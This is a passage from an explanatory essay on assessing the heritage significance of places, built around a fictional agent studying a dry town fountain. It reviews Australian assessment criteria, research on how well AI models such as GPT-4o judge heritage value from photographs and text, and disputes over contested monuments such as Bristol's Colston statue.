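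Two of his examples show that a feature's condition can be misleading. At Grandchester railway station in Queensland, a window sill is deeply worn because generations of station masters climbed on it to see whether the train from Brisbane was on time. On Cockatoo Island in Sydney Harbour, workers building a dock in the 1880s cut a trough into the base of a cliff to water their donkeys. Several Royal Navy sailors then died of typhoid, and people wrongly blamed the water. Somebody broke the lip of the trough so it could no longer hold water, and it has stayed broken since.

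An agent sent to improve the island would probably list the trough as damaged and mend it, erasing its most informative feature. A camera would show the broken lip but not that someone broke it deliberately. The written history covers the typhoid scare, but an agent relying on it alone would not know that the evidence was still there. This is why Kerr rejects plans in which the historian, the architect and the archaeologist each write a separate chapter, and wants one account that combines their evidence.

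He also warns against digging or opening up walls just to learn more, since this can destroy the evidence being sought. Small tests are acceptable when the policy depends on the answer. In the history society's archive, the equivalent precaution is to work on a read-only copy, because re-saving an old document can overwrite the date and author stored in it.

### Comparison, criteria and thresholds

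To establish whether a place is unusual, assessors have to compare it with others. *Assessing heritage significance* (NSW Department of Planning and Environment, 2023) therefore makes comparison a separate step, in which the assessor decides how widely to search, finds similar places and sets out what they share and how they differ. In Fremantle, Western Australia, the shipowner John Taylor put up a drinking fountain and horse trough in memory of his two sons. *Taylor Memorial Drinking Fountain & Horse Trough* (Register of Heritage Places, 2001) describes it as the state's only known monumental structure by Doulton, an English stoneware maker, which could not have been established by studying the fountain alone.

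Comparison can also raise the value of ordinary things. Kerr notes that a nearly intact set of corner pubs in a country town may be worth much more than separate studies of each pub would suggest. An agent could search thousands of digitised register entries in an afternoon, which few human assessors could do. But registers mostly contain what earlier assessors thought worth listing, so they are a poor guide to how many plain benches or modest fountains survive.

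The assessor then tests the place against published criteria. New South Wales has seven:

- importance in the course of history
- association with an important person or group
- aesthetic, creative or technical achievement
- a strong or special association with a community, for social, cultural or spiritual reasons
- potential for research
- rarity
- being representative of a type

A place needs to meet only one of the criteria, but the guidelines include questions meant to weed out weak claims. These include whether the link with history is incidental, as it is for many old farmhouses, and whether there is evidence for it beyond local legend.

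Each criterion also has a threshold for local and for state significance. In Victoria, whether a place's social value is of local or state significance depends on how far the place's influence reaches. The Heritage Council of Victoria compares the Shrine of Remembrance in Melbourne with the war memorial in the town of Colac. Both are part of the same history of war and mourning, but the Shrine matters to people across the state, while the Colac memorial matters mainly to people in and around the town.

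The NSW department says these levels do not rank places by importance. Kerr would keep them out of assessments because they have become a way of deciding which level of government manages a place. Rating a place "local" does not mean that residents would mind losing it less. The department adds that many places without legal protection are valuable to their communities. If the agent searches the register and does not find the fountain, it has learned only that nobody has listed it.

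Kerr was also wary of applying one standard set of criteria everywhere. He preferred to write the questions after analysing the evidence. For several prisons, forts and university buildings, he began with just three headings: what the place can demonstrate through surviving evidence, its associations that left no trace, and its formal or aesthetic qualities. His approach produces better questions about a particular place, but a fixed list makes it easier to notice when an assessor has skipped a kind of value. An agent could write its own questions and use the published list to check them.

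Critics call heritage assessment subjective. Victoria's guide to its state criteria, reproduced in Surf Coast Shire's *Surf Coast Heritage Study Stage 2C*, accepts that opinions differ and change but describes the process as "rigorous and objective". "Objective" seems too strong for a judgement about whether an association is "special". But a good assessment shows which evidence supports each claim, so readers can say exactly where they disagree.

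### A fountain in Brisbane

A reader can check the Queensland Heritage Register's short assessment, *Eagle Street Fountain*, in this way. The fountain stands at a street junction in central Brisbane, and the state added it to the register in 1992. The table lists the entry's claims beside the evidence it gives for them.

| Criterion | Claim | Evidence in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| A: Queensland's history | An excellent Victorian monument and public amenity, a landmark, and associated with the fireman James Mooney | The council and public subscribers paid £627 for it in 1878–80, as part of improving the look of the area |
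| D: characteristics of a type | An excellent Victorian monument and public amenity | Gothic arches, leafy capitals and a ribbed spire, in porphyry, sandstone, granite and marble |
| E: aesthetic significance | Fine design and workmanship, and a landmark | It is 10 metres high, and a large fig tree nearby helps it to stand out now that tall buildings surround it |
| H: association with a person | Associated with Mooney, a volunteer who died fighting a fire in 1877 | Its popular name, donations towards a memorial to him, and a tablet added in 1988 |

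The evidence for design and materials is strong, since anyone can go and look at them. The claim about Queensland's history has less separate support, because the entry uses the same sentences for criterion A as for the other criteria. The fig tree is a useful detail for an agent because a plan to cut it down and "open up" the monument might make the fountain harder to notice.

The fountain's association with Mooney is the most instructive claim. According to Monument Australia's *James Mooney*, people "mistakenly believed" it was his memorial, and the original inscription names the 1879 council, not Mooney. The Queensland Heritage Register traces the popular name to donations people gave at the time towards a memorial, but adds that the official memorial stands over his grave in Toowong Cemetery. A tablet added during a 1988 restoration dedicated the fountain to Mooney and other firemen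 who had died on duty.

If a resident tells an agent that the town built this fountain for Mooney, the statement is good evidence of what the fountain means to people, even though it is poor evidence of why the town built it. Kerr's demand for corroboration applies to the historical claim. An agent that discarded the statement after finding it false would miss why the tablet was added in 1988. But if the agent read only the tablet, it could wrongly report that Brisbane had put up the fountain as a memorial.

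Inscriptions can be a poor guide even to a real memorial. The war memorial fountain at Cunnamulla, in the dry Queensland outback, does not list the dead, because their names are on an honour board in the Civic Centre. The Queensland Government suggests that the fountain's makers may have chosen water, which is scarce there, as a fitting symbol of sacrifice.

### Grading each part

The Brisbane entry assesses the fountain as a whole, but anyone planning changes also needs to know which parts make it significant. For complex places, Kerr suggests grading the parts by significance on a four-level scale. He separately identifies "intrusive" items, which damage the character of a place.

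| Grade | Kerr's example |
|---|---|
| Exceptional | Sydney Opera House |
| Considerable | The Commonwealth Bank on Martin Place, Sydney |
| Some | The Civic Hotel, Sydney |
| Little | A 1970s brick-veneer cottage for the superintendent of Parramatta Gaol |
| Intrusive | The education building at Goulburn prison |

As the last example shows, an "intrusive" element may still be useful. The conservation plan for Goulburn recommends removing or modifying intrusive elements but lets the prison delay this while it still needs them. For the agent in the square, this grade matters as much as the top one because it identifies what the council can remove in good conscience.

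Kerr decides how many grades of significance to use only when the analysis is well advanced. He used three for Admiralty House in Sydney and none for Fort Denison, where almost all the fabric was highly significant. Whatever the scale, assessors have to give reasons for their ratings. The Register of Heritage Places rates the authenticity of the Taylor fountain in Fremantle "moderate/high", marking it down because the fountain had been moved from its original site and its tap and some of its tiles had been replaced.

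Grades based on how much original material survives can miss what people value about a place. The NSW department's table associates a "high" grade with a high degree of original fabric, although the department warns that grading may not suit places valued for intangible reasons. Luna Park, a 1930s amusement park on Sydney Harbour, is such a place. Mackay reports that very little of its original fabric survives and that builders have completely reconstructed its best-known feature, a giant laughing face. People value the park's design, its continued use as an amusement park and its part in what he calls the "collective childhood" of Sydney. An agent that graded the park by the age of its materials would give the face a low grade.

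### Finding social value

The Heritage Council of Victoria says that communities give a place social value "through communal interaction over time". This interaction may leave no physical evidence for an assessor to inspect. The council's list of places likely to have social value, which draws on Chris Johnston's *What is Social Value?* (1992), includes markets and community centres to which people have become attached for more than their usefulness. Kerr says that a modest-looking place can acquire meaning through use and familiarity, and that the assessor is responsible for explaining people's affection for it.

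An assessor in Victoria has to identify a present-day community, show that its attachment to the place is strong or special, and show how long that attachment has lasted. A generation, or 25 to 30 years, is a rough guide, but a large community with an intense attachment can make up for a shorter history. The attachment may lapse and resume, as long as it is current. The Victorian Government's *Victorian heritage guidelines*, last updated in May 2026, also require a "present-day" community for local places. If people stopped gathering at a fountain decades ago, an assessor would consider the fountain under historic value.

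The way an assessor studies a community depends on the kind of community it is. Former residents of an orphanage or a migrant hostel may share an experience central to their identity. The Heritage Council of Victoria warns that it may be unethical for outsiders to speculate about what the place means to such people, so the assessor should ask them. A large, loose community, such as the people who go to a sports ground, may have no spokesperson, so the assessor can rely more on observation. The council still wants some direct contact in every case, to make sure that strong attachment is not just assumed.

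The direct methods include interviews, workshops, surveys, discussions of photographs, and walks or mapping exercises. Walks can reveal details that an interview would miss. A woman in the square might tell an interviewer that she is fond of the fountain, then stop during a walk at the stretch of rim where her family stands every year. If several people mark where they stand on a plan, the agent will know which part of the paving the gathering needs.

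Observation shows what people do but not always why. Eighty people who attend an annual event at a place evidently value the event, but they might be just as happy to hold it in a hall. The Heritage Council of Victoria therefore asks for community comments showing that people value the place and its link with the event. It is equally cautious about counting likes or members of online groups. An assessor should ask who wrote a post, where and for whom, whether the writer took the photograph, and whether the place was under threat at the time.

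Social value is harder to assess when a place is under threat. People sometimes discover how much they care about a place only when they might lose it, and some communities do not become visible until then. But a proposal for change can also provoke strong feelings that may not reflect a long attachment, so the council does not accept protest on its own as proof of social value. Evidence from before the proposal helps to distinguish long attachment from a reaction to the proposal. Silence is also hard to interpret, because people connected with a painful or stigmatised event may need time before they are ready to speak as a community.

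Some scholars doubt that experts should have so much control over this process. Mackay cites criticisms that build on Laurajane Smith's idea of an "authorized heritage discourse", a way of talking about heritage that puts experts' judgements above those of the people who live with a place. He replies that these critics do not always know how the charter works in practice, but he also describes a shift in the profession from "expert" to "facilitator". The critics have a good point about social value, because although an expert can date a fountain alone, the people who gather there know best what it means to them, even if they are wrong about its history.

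### What an agent could collect

Much of this evidence is within an agent's reach, but each kind leaves something out.

| Evidence | What the agent could obtain | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Dates, costs and official reasons for repairs | Unpaid care, and reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Edit histories in an archive | Who renamed, copied or restored a file, and when | Why they did it, and what happened to the original before someone scanned it |
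| Photographs | Earlier states of a place, and past gatherings | The occasion and the people's names, if there is no caption |
| Local news | Organisers, anniversaries and old disputes | Groups that reporters ignored, and quiet years when nothing seemed newsworthy |
| Patterns of use | How many people come, when, and where they stop | Whether they care about the place or only the activity |
| Conversation | Memories, associations and the names people use | Anyone who will not talk to an agent, or is not ready to talk at all |

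Even if an agent conducted hundreds of interviews, the number would not make up for reaching the wrong people. The Heritage Council of Victoria describes a hybrid approach that might suit an agent better, in which the assessor finds a person or organisation that the community accepts as its representative and plans the research with them. At the fountain, the agent could ask the organisers of the gathering whom to approach and how.

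### The fountain's statement of significance

Finally, the assessor writes down the conclusions. Kerr wants the general statement to be less than a page long, to give reasons rather than retell the history, and to refer readers to the supporting evidence. In New South Wales, the assessor then shows the conclusions to the owner and the people who supplied information. Older guidelines from Australia ICOMOS also told practitioners to identify anything unresolved.

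In a submission to NSW Parliament, a practitioner complains that long reports have become formulaic and that builders rarely consult them once construction starts. An agent could at least check the statement before every step of the work, if the statement is clear about which features matter.

In this fictional example, the agent has now assessed the dry fountain in the square. Council minutes show that the fountain opened in 1887 and supplied drinking water until 1958, when the town finished piping water to every house. Old maps show five other public fountains, none of which survives. Newspaper photographs show people gathering round the dry basin every October since 1991. The agent interviewed both organisers and 14 other people who attend, and walked round the square with six of them. The interviewees said they pour jugs of water into the basin in memory of neighbours who have died that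 year. When roadworks closed the square in 2009, the organisers booked a church hall, but most people went to the barriers nearest the fountain.

The agent could then write the following statement. It makes no recommendation, because that belongs to the policy step.

> The fountain matters most to the residents who have gathered there each October since at least 1991 to remember neighbours who died during the year. They value the place as well as the occasion. When roadworks closed the square in 2009, most of them gathered at the barriers beside the fountain rather than in a hall. By pouring water into the dry basin, they have given it a symbolic meaning that its builders did not intend. The fountain also has historic value for the town, as the last of six that supplied drinking water before every house had a tap. The basin, its rim and the open paving on the south side, where people stand,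 are of considerable significance. The carved stonework is of some significance, and the disconnected pump is of little. The advertising panel bolted to the rim in 2004 is intrusive. These grades compare the parts of the fountain with one another, not with other monuments. The people interviewed disagreed about whether they would like the fountain to run again, and some felt that the ceremony only makes sense if the basin is dry. The agent has not spoken to anyone who used to attend and stopped.

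## How well AI models identify heritage value

Assessing the fountain required council minutes, old maps and interviews with 16 people. An agent could also show an AI model a photograph of the fountain and get an assessment within seconds. The weight that assessment deserves depends on how well the model can identify heritage value.

A model may recall facts about a famous place, such as who sculpted a well-known statue. It may recognise conventional signs of age and style, such as cast-iron scrollwork, on a bench that appears nowhere in its training data. It may also infer local attachment from scattered evidence, for instance that people meet at a dry basin every October. A model can do the first two well and still fail to identify a bench that matters to someone because their father used to sit there.

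### Sweden's survey of façades

The European Union's Energy Performance of Buildings Directive requires member states to plan building renovations, and lets them adapt the requirements for buildings with heritage value. Sweden has no complete register of such buildings. The Swedish National Heritage Board therefore worked with RISE, a Swedish research institute, to test whether a language model could help identify them from street photographs. *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values* (Johansson, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project obtained scores for 154,710 energy certificates, which cover blocks of flats and non-residential buildings.

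Software drew a line from each wall of a building to the nearest road and looked for a camera position within 50 metres that had a clear, nearly head-on view. The team then sent about 281,000 Google Street View images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and instructed it to answer as a heritage expert. The model had to fill in a form with details such as style, façade material and number of floors, and give a heritage indicator from 1 to 100. It received no worked examples. The team dropped buildings that the model rated as poorly visible. If one certificate had several images, the team kept the building with the highest score.

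The researchers first asked the model to class each building as high or low in heritage value, but they gave this up because the answers were inconsistent. In RISE's *Can AI be used to future-proof built cultural heritage?*, Tim Johansson recalls that they also tried asking for a rating from 1 to 100 and found that the model was "taking shortcuts". The team replaced the direct question with at least 20 to 30 items, drawing on the authorities' checklists for human surveyors, so that the model had to describe a building before rating it.

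The form also produced answers about floors and age that people could check against the certificates. The model's floor count matched the certificate for about 62% of buildings. The model dated 812 buildings to around the year 1000, whereas the certificates list six. Johansson and colleagues preferred such short answers to written descriptions because fluent text easily impresses people. The heritage indicator was much harder to check because no national register gives the right answer.

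### The cut-off of 50

The Heritage Board already counted buildings as having heritage value if they had national or local protection or dated from before 1920 (or were registered under 1929, a default year for older buildings). It used the model only to add buildings outside these groups, and its experts thought that about 1% of the national stock would be a reasonable addition. The Board chose a cut-off score of 50 because it added about that share (5 million of 490 million square metres of heated floor area). A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that a building has a 50% chance of being valuable.

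The size of the group was very sensitive to the choice of cut-off, because most of the model's scores were multiples of ten. A cut-off of 51 would have excluded the buildings that scored exactly 50, which made up 77% of the added floor area. A cut-off of 40 would have nearly tripled that area, to about 14 million square metres. The model also rarely gave high scores, and no building received 100, even among those with national protection.

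In December 2024, heritage experts inspected ten of the selected buildings in each of five places and found features associated with heritage value in every one. This is good evidence about the buildings the model selected, although the experts looked mainly at those that had scored 50. Because they inspected only selected buildings, their findings cannot show how many valuable ones fell below the cut-off.

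That number could be large. Buildings with a score below 50 and no other claim to heritage value account for about 304 million square metres. If experts found heritage value in 5% of that area (a hypothetical figure), the method would have missed 15 million square metres while finding 5 million. To learn the real figure, experts would have to inspect a random sample of low-scoring buildings, preferably without seeing the scores. The team's map for expert review displays the predicted score beside each photograph, which could influence the experts' judgement because people tend to defer to automated answers.

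The Board used the results only to describe the building stock as a whole. A façade is a small part of what an assessor needs, and the model judged each one without its surroundings, history or users. The Board accepted that it would miss some buildings. Such omissions matter less in a national total than in a decision about one address, and errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in a total. An agent deciding what to do with a single bench can't rely on errors cancelling out.

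### Wood, stone and income

Locally protected buildings provide the best evidence of what the model tended to miss. Among buildings with a usable photograph, 64% of the locally protected floor area scored below 50, compared with 26% of the nationally protected floor area. Swedish municipalities often find heritage value in modest, everyday places and in modern buildings. The average locally protected building dates from 1921, and the average nationally protected one from 1841. Johansson and colleagues call the model's approach conservative because it favoured ornament, classical design and signs of great age.

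Age alone does not explain the pattern. The table compares buildings from before 1900.

| Buildings from before 1900 | Share that passed the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Wooden façade | 24.8% |
| Plaster façade | 53.3% |
| Brick façade | 68.7% |
| Stone façade | 79.7% |
| Poorest areas (average disposable income below 300,000 kronor a year) | 34.6% |
| Richest areas (above 600,000 kronor) | 78.0% |
| Outside Stockholm | 41.5% |
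| Stockholm | 69.0% |

The Board counted such old buildings as heritage regardless of their score, so these gaps affected only how it classified newer ones. Among buildings from 1920 to 1944, 3.2% of wooden façades passed compared with 48.4% of stone ones, and 4.3% passed in the poorest areas compared with 31.6% in the richest. An agent that used the score without the Board's age rule would apply the same preferences to old buildings too.

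Part of each gap may reflect real differences between buildings. New construction styles often reached Stockholm first, and its buildings are older on average. Richer people tend to live in buildings with heritage value, so a fair assessor might also give higher scores in rich areas. Stone façades were probably expensive, and builders who paid for them may have paid for ornament as well. The stone figures are also based on few buildings. Only 450 certificates of any age have a stone façade, compared with 35,515 for wood. The model itself assigned these façade labels.

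The lower scores for wooden buildings look harder to justify. Wood is more common among locally protected buildings, so some of the low scores probably went to buildings that a local authority had already judged worth protecting. The model did give high scores to log buildings and to an early type of plank-built house, whose heritage value is well established in the literature, unlike that of ordinary wooden houses.

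A fairer comparison would test whether the model's scores still differed by income or material among buildings that experts had rated as equally valuable. Even this would miss any bias that the experts shared with the model. Värmdö kommun, a municipality near Stockholm, acknowledges in its heritage guidance that people used to value upper-class heritage above the homes and workplaces of everyone else, and that they still see the value of exclusive architecture more easily than that of the mass housing of Sweden's "million programme". If a model learned from judgements shaped by these preferences, its agreement with them would not be evidence that it is fair.

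### Checking the model against Stockholm's inventory

Unlike the rest of Sweden, Stockholm has a comprehensive inventory in which experts from the city museum have rated individual buildings. Dabrock, Johansson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Building Heritage Assessment Using Street-Level Imagery*, used it to test what GPT-4o could extract from photographs. They merged the museum's classes into high, medium and low, then trained a separate, conventional classifier to predict the class from GPT-4o's answers. They tested the classifier on buildings it had not seen.

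They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the class "high", precision is the share of buildings labelled high that really are high, and recall is the share of all high buildings that the classifier finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A macro F1 score is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Here is an invented example with 100 buildings.

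| True class | Labelled high | Labelled medium | Labelled low | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (10 buildings) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Medium (70 buildings) | 1 | 66 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Low (20 buildings) | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0.69 |

For the class "high", precision is 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and recall is 4 out of 10, or 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.53. The macro F1 is 0.70. The classifier labelled 82 of the 100 buildings correctly but missed six of the ten most valuable.

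In Stockholm, the best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.71 using GPT-4o's answers about façade photographs together with register data on each building's age and type. With GPT-4o's answers alone, it scored 0.60 and tended to classify buildings of both high and low heritage value as medium. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes would have scored about 0.35, so the photographs clearly contained useful information. But a classifier with only the register data scored about 0.66, so adding GPT-4o's answers raised the score by only about 0.05.

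The museum had left some buildings in the inventory unclassified, for example because they were too young, and Dabrock and colleagues counted these as "low". The classifier therefore learned to treat unassessed buildings as having little value.

In a side experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o each building's true construction year but asked it to estimate the year from the image alone. It returned the supplied year in all but one of 1,388 cases. A model may likewise repeat a judgement from the council's brief as its own, which is another reason for the agent to assess the square before it receives the brief.

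The classifier worked less well outside Stockholm, and Sweden lacks the data to train one for every region, so the Heritage Board used GPT-4o's raw score instead for the national survey.

### Famous buildings and newer models

The Swedish survey includes one very famous building, the Turning Torso skyscraper in Malmö. GPT-4o recognised it and correctly gave its floor count as 54. It gave the same count for two other addresses, where the tower was visible in the background behind buildings that had been torn down.

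*Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' estimates of a building's age depend on its fame. It tested more than 30 models on photographs of 55,546 buildings from Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years of the construction date for 58% of buildings whose Wikipedia pages had over 100,000 views a year, but for only 24% of those with fewer than 100 views.

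The language models probably did better on famous buildings because they had memorised facts about landmarks. Famous buildings are unlikely to be easier to date, since image classifiers that had no text to remember did slightly worse on them. One fell from 17% to 13%. Even the obscure buildings in this test have a Wikipedia page, unlike the bench and the fountain in the square.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also dated altered buildings less accurately. Its average error was 21 years for unrenovated buildings, 35 for renovated ones and 57 for rebuilt ones. The researchers scored each answer against the original construction year, so a model that correctly identified new stonework could still lose marks. A single date is also a poor summary of an old place that people have kept repairing.

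All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at interpreting façades. *Tanawpamana* (2026) tests several later models on Philippine heritage sites, though mostly the smaller, cheaper versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall, but it got only 59% of the questions about a site's official heritage designation right. No other model got more than half of those questions right, and the lowest score was 34%.

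The same test asked where each site was, giving the model either the site's name or a picture of it. Every model did worse with the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 91% to 84%, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each dropped by 24 percentage points. The models often failed to recognise sites in pictures even when they could locate them by name. An agent with a camera should therefore use its location to find a place's name, then search under that name.

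Tests of how well models identify heritage value usually start from an official list. *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) covers World Heritage sites in China, and *SDUs DAISY* (2026) draws its questions from Denmark's official cultural canon. A high score shows that a model can answer questions about heritage that institutions have already recognised. This is useful when a council is checking a listed statue, but it doesn't help the council assess an unlisted fountain.

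### Reading and writing about heritage

Much of the evidence about a place is text, which language models handle more easily than photographs. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, lists World Heritage sites under ten criteria, six cultural and four natural. In *WHOSe Heritage*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained small language models to identify which criterion a single sentence from a site's official justification supported.

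The best models ranked the right criterion first about 71% of the time and in their top three about 94%. The cultural criteria overlap, which made them harder to identify than the natural ones. For example, a sentence about the churches of Venice may praise them as masterpieces and also describe a type of architecture. The models most clearly overused the label "masterpiece", and on average more than half of the sentences they gave it to belonged under another criterion.

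Eight heritage researchers then rated the models' labels for 56 sentences about Venice, some of them from social media, without knowing that a computer had chosen the labels. They generally found the chosen criteria more relevant than a random one. But they disagreed sharply about a sentence that a model had labelled "masterpiece", which said that the station was completed in 1952 to a named architect's design. Some accepted the label, while others objected that naming an architect does not make a building a masterpiece, and wanted to know more about its history and how it compared with other buildings.

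Their objection points to a gap in the classifier, which recognises sentences that sound like a justification but cannot check whether the claims in them are true or whether a hundred other stations are just as good. Bai and colleagues describe their system as a replica of the "collective authoritarian view" and warn that the official texts may contain historical unfairness. In *(Re)framing built heritage through the machinic gaze*, Arora, Magee and Munn (2024) argue similarly that models trained on large picture collections reproduce the way tourists and experts look at heritage. When they ran official photographs of World Heritage sites through a 2023 captioning system, the captions were generic and often only five to ten words long.

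An agent also risks introducing errors into the statement of significance it has to draft. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, examined texts by five open-source models and found notable cultural misalignments in more than 65% of the texts, including false historical facts and oversimplified accounts of a culture. Such errors could be hard to spot in a confidently written paragraph. Dabrock and colleagues advise against giving model-written descriptions of buildings to people without heritage training, and would give those readers only short, fixed categories.

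A 2025 evaluation by Zhao and Wang, cited by Johansson and colleagues, tested language models on intangible heritage, which means living practices such as crafts and festivals. Their answers contained fewer fabrications when the models were given relevant context. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller test in which a model can search a digital archive of the Hakka people of Taiwan. Its answers are graded at six levels, from remembering a fact to analysing, evaluating and creating. The agent in the square needs the higher levels because it has to work out what a newspaper report of a gathering implies about the fountain.

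### Local attachment

*Heri-Graphs* (2022) comes closest of these studies to detecting what places mean to people outside the official record. It applied classifiers like Bai's to social media posts from Amsterdam, Suzhou and Venice. Many posts from Amsterdam and Suzhou seemed to fit UNESCO's criterion for associations, such as links with events, ideas or beliefs, although UNESCO had not listed either place under it. A model can therefore detect possible values that an official listing omits.

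However, the posts are only a starting point, because they come from people who chose to write online about three much-visited places, and many of the writers may have been visitors. The classifier can identify posts that resemble UNESCO's language about associations, but it can't determine whether the writers would miss the place. An agent could use the same method to find people to interview.

The "social" field in the Stockholm study was not among the ten most useful predictors of the museum's classes. Dabrock and colleagues infer that the social side of heritage value is the hardest to judge from a façade, but the wording of the question may also explain the result. It asked the model to rate how attractive a building was, how positively different groups saw it and how it served the community, with "beautiful" and "safe" as examples of good associations and "ugly" and "boring" as bad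 ones. People can be deeply attached to an ugly building, so the question did not measure attachment directly. The worn bench would probably get a low score however many people loved it.

The prompt also required the minimum score wherever the model had neither evidence nor outside knowledge. This rule discourages invention, but it treats missing knowledge as a lack of value, as the robot did when it broke the distant vase. The national survey dated 812 buildings to around the year 1000, although nearly half of them were built in the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s. The same rule may explain these dates if the survey used it, since 1000 was the earliest year the model could give in the Stockholm prompt.

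A wrong social score is harder to spot than an absurd date. Anyone can see that a 1970s block of flats is not a thousand years old. A social score of 1 for the fountain would be just as wrong, but the council might mistake it for a finding and act on it. The form therefore needs a separate "not known" answer, which the agent should treat as a reason to go and ask.

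## When people disagree about what a feature means

An agent can find out who made a statue in a town square, when, and whom it represents, and still not know whether to leave it standing. Residents who honour the statue's subject and residents who want it removed may agree on all of those facts but disagree about what it means to have that person on a plinth in the middle of town.

People have long argued about whether significance already exists in a place for assessors to find, or whether people create it by remembering, campaigning and deciding. If it already exists, disagreement suggests that somebody is mistaken or badly informed, which research could help correct, but if people create it, further research may only describe the disagreement in more detail.

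### Whether significance is found or made

The best argument for expert assessment is that some significance would never be noticed without it. In The Rocks, an old quarter of Sydney, the state government cleared a block of houses, hotels and a bakery after bubonic plague reached the city. The land later became a car park, and people largely forgot what lay underneath. In 1994 archaeologists checked the site before a planned development and uncovered whole streets, the remains of buildings and hundreds of thousands of objects, many of them from the early convict settlement. A survey of residents the year before would probably have found nobody attached to the car park. A youth hostel designed to leave the ruins in place now stands over them.

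Richard Mackay, who describes the site in his essay for Getty, also defends values-based assessment in general. Assessors set out all the values of a place, including conflicting ones, so that decision-makers can weigh them openly against costs and legal duties. Without such an account, the loudest party or the landowner may prevail by default.

But people also created some of the site's value during the dig. Hundreds of volunteers took part and the media followed it, and the public grew attached to the streets the archaeologists found. Mackay counts this attachment as "newly created social values".

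Laurajane Smith goes much further in *Discourses of heritage* (2012), arguing that heritage is something people do, a process of negotiating memory, identity and values in response to present needs. On her account, the October gathering is itself the heritage, and the fountain is where people perform it.

Smith traces the expert-centred "authorised heritage discourse" to European debates among architects and archaeologists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and says that UNESCO and ICOMOS spread it internationally. This discourse treats value as innate in old, grand and attractive things, which experts must look after for future generations. Because the value seems to belong to the object, people overlook the experts' role in deciding what is valuable and mistake expert preferences for neutral fact.

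In Smith's view, this arrangement means officials can dismiss other understandings of heritage as the special pleading of minorities, and can turn a conflict about justice into a technical question of site management. It also gives experts authority and access to sites, so they have an interest in keeping it. Smith notes that Aboriginal communities in Australia have publicly challenged the experts, and she does not claim that the experts always win.

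The experts' self-interest is a reason to check their judgements, but it does not show that they were wrong about the convict streets. Smith's argument is more persuasive when applied to how experts decide which evidence is important. Her list of the qualities they favour closely matches the qualities to which GPT-4o gave high scores in Swedish façades. An agent that reported such a score as a measurement would be doing what Smith accuses the profession of doing.

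The two views are compatible if assessors find the evidence and people decide what it means to them, partly by arguing about it. In that case, an agent cannot infer all of the meaning beforehand. Methods that infer preferences from the state of a room assume that those preferences already existed and shaped the room. Residents who have never discussed the statue may not have a settled view for the agent to discover, and they may change their minds after listening to one another. The agent can record what people think now and predict what they might decide, but even an accurate prediction does not replace their decision.

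### What the charters require

The 1999 revision of the Burra Charter acknowledged that the values of a place may conflict. Article 12 calls for the participation of people for whom a place has significant associations and meanings, or who have cultural responsibilities for it. Under Article 13, practitioners should recognise, respect and encourage the co-existence of cultural values, especially when they conflict, but neither article specifies which values should prevail.

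Conflicting accounts can often coexist easily in an archive. If two families give different accounts of a photograph, the agent can keep both captions and note who supplied each. A dispute over where a statue belongs is harder to accommodate, because the statue cannot stand on its plinth and in a museum at the same time.

The Nara Document on Authenticity deals with disagreement between cultures. Forty-five representatives from 28 countries drafted it in Japan in 1994, partly because European ideas about original material did not suit Japanese wooden buildings, which carpenters periodically take apart or, at the Ise Shrine, replace with new ones. The document says that people must judge heritage within its own cultural context, and that no fixed criteria suit every culture. An agent trained mostly on English-language heritage writing should therefore not apply that writing's standards to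 a shrine in Japan.

The rule helps less when the parties live in the same town. The statue's context could be that of the generation that put it up, the admirers who lay wreaths there, or the descendants of people its subject harmed. The Nara Document recognises that judgements may differ even within one culture, but it does not explain how to choose between them.

### The Colston statue in Bristol

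On 13 November 1895 Bristol unveiled a statue of Edward Colston (1636–1721) celebrating him as a benefactor of the city. Colston had also been a leading official of the Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved Africans, and from the late twentieth century more and more people objected to the honour. On 7 June 2020 Black Lives Matter protesters pulled the statue down and rolled it into the harbour. Four people later stood trial for criminal damage. According to The Conversation's *Plan to retain and explain controversial statues is flawed*, their defence argued that they had been "on the right side of history". They were acquitted.

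In the summer of 2021 the city's M Shed museum displayed the statue lying down, still dented and covered in graffiti, beside a survey about its future. The We Are Bristol History Commission published the results in its February 2022 report, *The Colston Statue*.

| Response | All respondents | Bristol respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Put the statue on display in a Bristol museum | 74% | 80% |
| Add a plaque about the events of 7 June 2020 | 65% | 71% |
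| Use the plinth for temporary artworks | 49% | 58% |
| Feel positive about the toppling | 56% | 65% |
| Feel negative about the toppling | 36% | 27% |

The survey drew 13,984 responses from people who chose to take part, not from a random sample. Just over half lived in Bristol, and a group called Save our Statues urged its sympathisers to respond. Within the city, the response rate ranged from 268 per 10,000 residents in Easton to 60 in Hartcliffe and Withywood. Black and Asian residents were under-represented.

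The Commission held events in schools and in neighbourhoods where few people had responded. When it analysed the written comments, it sampled an equal proportion of residents from every ward, more than 2,000 people in all. It doesn't say that it weighted the percentages in the table in a similar way. Weighting by neighbourhood could hardly have overturned the majority for a museum, since support was at least 73% at every level of deprivation. But it could not have corrected for the difference between people who answer surveys about statues and people who don't.

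The total of 80% also combines groups with very different levels of support. Among Bristol respondents, 83% to 85% of those in the white groups wanted the statue in a museum, compared with 54% of Black respondents. The Commission suggests that some people feared a museum would go on glorifying Colston. One wrote that, as a Black person, "I personally wouldn't want to come and visit the museum". Black people made up about 4% of respondents, so even if all of them had rejected the museum, the total would have been about 78%.

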